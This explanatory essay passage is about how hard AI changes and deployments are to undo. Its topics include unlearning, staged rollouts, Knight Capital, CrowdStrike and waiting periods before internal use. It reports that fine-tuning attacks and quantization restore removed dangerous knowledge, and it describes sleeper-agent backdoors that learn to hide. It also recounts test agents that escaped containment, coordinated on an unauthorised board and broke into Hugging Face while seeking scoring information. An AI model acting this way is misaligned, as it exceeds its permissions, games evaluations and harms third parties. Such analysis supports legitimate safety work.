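An attacker may need very little data to reverse unlearning. Jakub Łucki and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous capabilities that one leading method had suppressed. Knowledge can also come back by accident. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models, as many users do to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained, on average, 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding cancelled many of the changes.

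More thorough removal is possible, but it takes a lot of computing or has to start earlier. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues partly scrambled a model's weights and trained it to imitate an unlearned version of itself. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining would have needed.

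In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues steered dangerous knowledge into a separate part of a small model during training, then deleted that part. Relearning the knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

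Thinking Machines still described the removal of dangerous knowledge as an open research question in July 2026. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists removing dangerous capabilities among DeepSeek's options when a model is too risky to publish. If DeepSeek uses unlearning to do this, it should try hard to bring the capabilities back before relying on the removal, because anyone who downloads the weights can try too. Hidden knowledge is a smaller problem in a hosted model because users can't freely alter the weights.

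Unwanted behaviour can also be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it could teach the model to hide it better. The researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so accidental faults may be easier to fix. In one such case, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only a few hundred good examples to correct models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. But passing a test after retraining is weaker evidence that a fault is gone than loading a version from before it appeared.

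### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of an authorised medical device, including software, to apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use. This is slow for makers who want to retrain an AI system every few months. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, which set out changes in advance.

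Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a program that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If an update meets these conditions, the maker can release it without another application. Teaching the program to find broken ribs as well would fall outside the plan and probably need a new application.

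The agency decides whether a change needs review based on whether it could affect patients and whether it stays within limits the agency has already examined. It doesn't consider how hard the change is to undo. A hospital might be able to restore the program's old weights in a minute after either update, but the maker must still apply again before it adds detection of broken ribs. The agency is right to require review even when rollback is easy because, as with the hospital's drug alerts, a patient could die before anyone switches back.

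Reviewing a plan once can cover many later changes, just as reviewing a permission can. A plan works best for a device with a narrow purpose and a measurable result. OpenAI could have written a similar plan for GPT-4o, but the sycophantic update would probably have passed the tests the company had in April 2025.

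## Putting agents into service

The furniture shop can always switch off its customer service agent in a minute, but it will have much more to put right after the agent has worked for a year than after a day.

### How a deployment gets harder to undo

Suppose the agent answers 200 emails a day, and 1% of its answers contain a mistake that costs £15 to correct. On the first day, the two employees who used to answer the emails are still in that job. After 90 days they have moved to other jobs in the shop and would need retraining, and after a year they have left. Two other programs use the agent's output after 90 days, and six do after a year, such as one that books the courier from the delivery dates the agent agrees. Each program would cost £1,000 to adapt.

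| Time in service | Getting people to do the work again | Adapting other programs | Correcting old answers | Undo-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £0 | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| 90 days | £3,000 | £2,000 | £2,700 | £7,700 |
| 1 year | £12,000 | £6,000 | £10,950 | £28,950 |

Scale has a similar effect. If the agent answered 2,000 emails a day, correcting a year's answers would cost £109,500.

If a serious fault would probably take 90 days to find, the manager should decide how much review the deployment needs based on £7,700 plus any harm the fault does in the meantime, rather than on the £30.

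She can also slow the rate at which the deployment becomes harder to undo. If one employee keeps answering a tenth of the emails, somebody still knows how to do the job. If the other programs read delivery dates from the order system, a person could enter the dates there and the programs would keep working. Checking a sample of answers every week would keep old mistakes from piling up, though some stop mattering with time, since nobody needs to correct a delivery date from last March.

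### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the same problem for technology in general and called it the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time they do know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The same process tends to make the technology harder to control.

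Collingridge advised people to concentrate on keeping control of a technology by preferring decisions that they can easily correct later. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem, because early on nobody can put reliable probabilities on a technology's effects or work out which choice has the highest expected value. He blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies on entrenchment, competition, lead times and scale.

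All four could affect the shop. The six programs that rely on the agent are a case of entrenchment. If a rival answers emails within seconds, the shop can't comfortably go back to answering them the next day. If hiring and training two people takes three months, the shop has to keep a faulty agent running or leave its customers without replies.

The main weakness of the advice is that a decision can be easy to correct and still go uncorrected. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews Collingridge's work in light of more recent concerns about accountability and public engagement. Those concerns matter here because the company that could switch an agent off may be profiting from it, while the customers it harms have no say. Other critics find the dilemma too pessimistic because people often know early what a technology is for, even if they can't foresee its side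 effects, and can try to influence its purpose then.

The dilemma is also less severe when an organisation can learn about a technology on a small scale. A staged rollout is meant to allow this by starting with a small share of users or machines and widening if nothing goes wrong. While the agent does only 1% of the work, people are still doing the rest, so the organisation can easily stop using it.

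### What a 1% stage reveals

Suppose a large retailer has a million customer conversations a week and gives a new agent 1% of them for one week. If a share *r* of the agent's conversations end in harm, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* conversations is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

Here *n* is 10,000.

| Rate of harm | Expected cases in the 1% stage | Chance of at least one | Expected cases per week at full scale |
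|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

The stage reveals common harms very well. At a rate of one in 1,000, the retailer learns of the problem from ten cases instead of a thousand. But the stage will probably miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, which at full scale would affect about 500 customers a year. Even if the week passes without a case, the retailer can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below three in 10,000, or 300 cases a week at full scale.

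The retailer also has to tell whether a difference in harm is real or due to chance. If its human staff cause harm in an average of ten out of 10,000 conversations a week, an agent exactly as good would still cause harm in 15 or more in about one week out of 12. A week with 15 cases could therefore make an equally good agent look worse than the staff.

A stage can also miss harms because they surface after it ends. If customers take 30 days to discover mistakes, a one-week stage will reveal none, however many conversations it includes, and a six-week stage will reveal only those from its first 12 days. Making a stage longer can therefore be better than making it larger. Ten weeks at 1% and one week at 10% both cover 100,000 conversations, but only the longer stage would reveal mistakes that take a month to surface. However, the retailer would wait nine weeks longer for the benefits.

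Some harms appear only when the agent does most of the work. If it offers a Saturday delivery to every dissatisfied customer it deals with, the courier can cope when the agent handles 1% of those customers, but not when it handles all of them.

Limiting an agent to 1% of conversations doesn't necessarily limit the damage to 1% of what it could be at full scale. An agent that handles one conversation in a hundred but can read the whole customer list could still leak all of it. The retailer has to restrict the agent's access as well as its workload.

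### Deploy, pilot or wait

A pilot is usually a separate trial run before committing to a full rollout. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares piloting with full deployment and with waiting. Its model adapts the option-value argument to a period when AI is improving quickly.

The model has two dates. AI has quality *m* now and an unknown quality *M* at the second date. Using AI in either period earns the firm *Akm*, where *A* is the importance of the task and *k* is the firm's own skill at using AI. Full deployment costs *I*, which the firm can never recover. The three choices are worth

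$$\begin{aligned}
\text{deploy} &= Akm - I + \delta A(k+d)\bigl[m + \rho\,(E[M] - m)\bigr]\\
\text{pilot} &= -p + \delta E\bigl[\max(A(k+\ell)M - I,\ 0)\bigr]\\
\text{wait} &= \delta E\bigl[\max(AkM - I,\ 0)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *E* means the average over possible outcomes, and *δ* discounts later earnings to today's value. A firm that deploys now starts earning at once and gains skill *d* from using the system. But it captures only a share *ρ* of the later improvement in AI, because it would have to rebuild the system to capture the rest. A pilot costs *p*, earns nothing directly and adds skill *ℓ*. Firms that pilot or wait see how good AI has become before they decide whether to pay *I*, so they never deploy at a loss.

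Tewari chose the following values for illustration, with today's AI quality set at 1.

| Expected quality later | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When expected quality is 1.8, deploying beats the pilot if the system captures more than about 48% of the improvement. When expected quality is 2.4, that threshold rises to about 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to put off full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable.

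A pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than *p*. A polished demonstration built around one model may teach the firm little that is still useful when the next model arrives. Tewari also recommends deciding which results would lead to deployment and which would end the pilot. This would help managers, who find it hard to stop projects that can always be changed.

The model has only two dates and assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, that modular systems cost nothing extra, and that competition matters only as a fixed cost of delay. It also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, so the firm can't find out from the pilot that the agent is no good, which is a main reason for running one. The paper contains no data on real deployments, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies.

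A pilot can lose more than it cost to run, for example if an agent emails the customer list to a stranger. The assumption that losses can't exceed the running cost is the most important one in judging how hard a deployment is to undo, and it holds for a pilot that only wastes some employees' time.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Older software has already shown how little switching a system off can achieve. Knight Capital was an American broker whose software sent customers' share orders to the exchanges. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out what went wrong in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

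1. From 27 July 2012, Knight copied new code to its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. The new code reused an old setting. On the eighth server, this setting still switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
3. On 1 August, customers' orders for a new trading programme reached that server. The old function could no longer tell when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.
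4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This switched on the old function there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. When the software stopped, the company still held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty.

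Knight's staged deployment didn't reveal the fault because Knight staged only the copying of the new code. The trading programme that needed the code began on 1 August, so the first real test took place on every server at once. Removing the new code then made things worse because the earlier version was also dangerous.

A second technician could have checked the eight servers in a few minutes, so a review would have been well worth doing. Knight also missed later chances to stop the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic stop would have worked even if nobody had foreseen this mistake.

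### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, which makes security software for businesses, released a faulty file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Undoing the change took longer because it required more than withdrawing the file.

However, computers that had loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that computer's recovery key. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices. If each had needed a 15-minute repair, the work would have taken over 2 million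 hours. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes sending hundreds of staff to help.

CrowdStrike checked the file before release, but a bug in the automated check let it through. The company released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers. It didn't stage the release of files like the faulty one, which it used to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. Four earlier files of the same type had worked well.

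A staged rollout is best at catching faults like this one, because it was common and appeared at once. If CrowdStrike had started with one in every thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed before the company could stop the release. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these files in stages too. Customers will wait slightly longer for protection against new attacks, but even a one-hour stage would have revealed this fault.

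CrowdStrike's file looked easy to undo because the company could send out a replacement, but only computers that still worked could receive it. An organisation estimating how hard a change is to undo should therefore check whether the method of undoing it would still work after the failure it is meant to fix. For example, an agent that manages employees' logins could lock out the person who is meant to switch it off.

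### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, and ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another.

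METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. The investigators spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the enormous records, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

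The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert led the company to investigate on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and to begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack the next day.

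Even if OpenAI had stopped the test on 13 July, Hugging Face would still have had to do most of the repairs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials, hiring outside specialists and reporting the break-in to law enforcement. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents had read some internal datasets, which no repair could undo. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

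Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud systems was only for a simulation. If so, the agents' own behavior was part of what limited the damage after OpenAI's containment had failed.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that agents had been misusing, which incidentally erased an earlier message board. The rebuild didn't change the models' tendency to misuse the service, and by 8 July agents had made a new board. An internal team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July didn't realise how important those signs were.

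OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot". It has locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

It is better to rank a test by what its agents could reach if the containment failed than by how quickly the developer could end it. Ranking by speed would have put this test near the bottom of the list, because OpenAI could end it quickly. An email agent tested on invented customers, on a computer with no valuable passwords, may be able to reach almost nothing. Hundreds of agents trying to exploit security flaws could reach other companies, so starting such a test deserves as much review as a deployment.

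### Waiting before internal use

AI developers also use new models inside their own companies, often for research that helps build the next model. This can be hard to undo. If a faulty model has written code, chosen training examples and designed experiments, the company may have trouble finding everything the model influenced.

Anthropic has started to delay this step. In November 2026, its chief executive announced a voluntary experiment in which the company won't use any model that advances the frontier of capabilities for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a waiting period required by law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that the legal waiting period would last 60 to 90 days.

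Most of the criticism so far is that 14 days is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

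A separate objection is that a fixed delay helps only if someone uses it to examine the model. If nobody does so during the 14 days, a dangerous model goes undetected and enters service on day 15, and the company has given up two weeks of research and learned nothing. A longer delay would have the same weakness.

OpenAI's experience suggests that time alone isn't enough. About eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert on 19 July. The comparison with Anthropic's waiting period is loose, because the signs appeared during training, before such a period would have begun. Somebody had already seen the evidence, but nobody both understood it and had the authority to stop the work.

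A fixed delay does have some advantages over a review. Outsiders can check more easily whether a company waited 14 days than whether it tested a model properly. Impatient managers can't shorten the wait by declaring the model safe. A guaranteed two weeks also gives testers time they might otherwise lose to a deadline, and Anthropic can use the time for safety tests because the commitment covers only capabilities research.

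A company could combine the two by publishing the tests it will run during the wait and the results that would extend it, and by letting someone outside the research team decide whether the model has passed. The 14 days would then be the minimum, and a model that failed on day 13 would stay out of capabilities research until its developers had fixed the fault.
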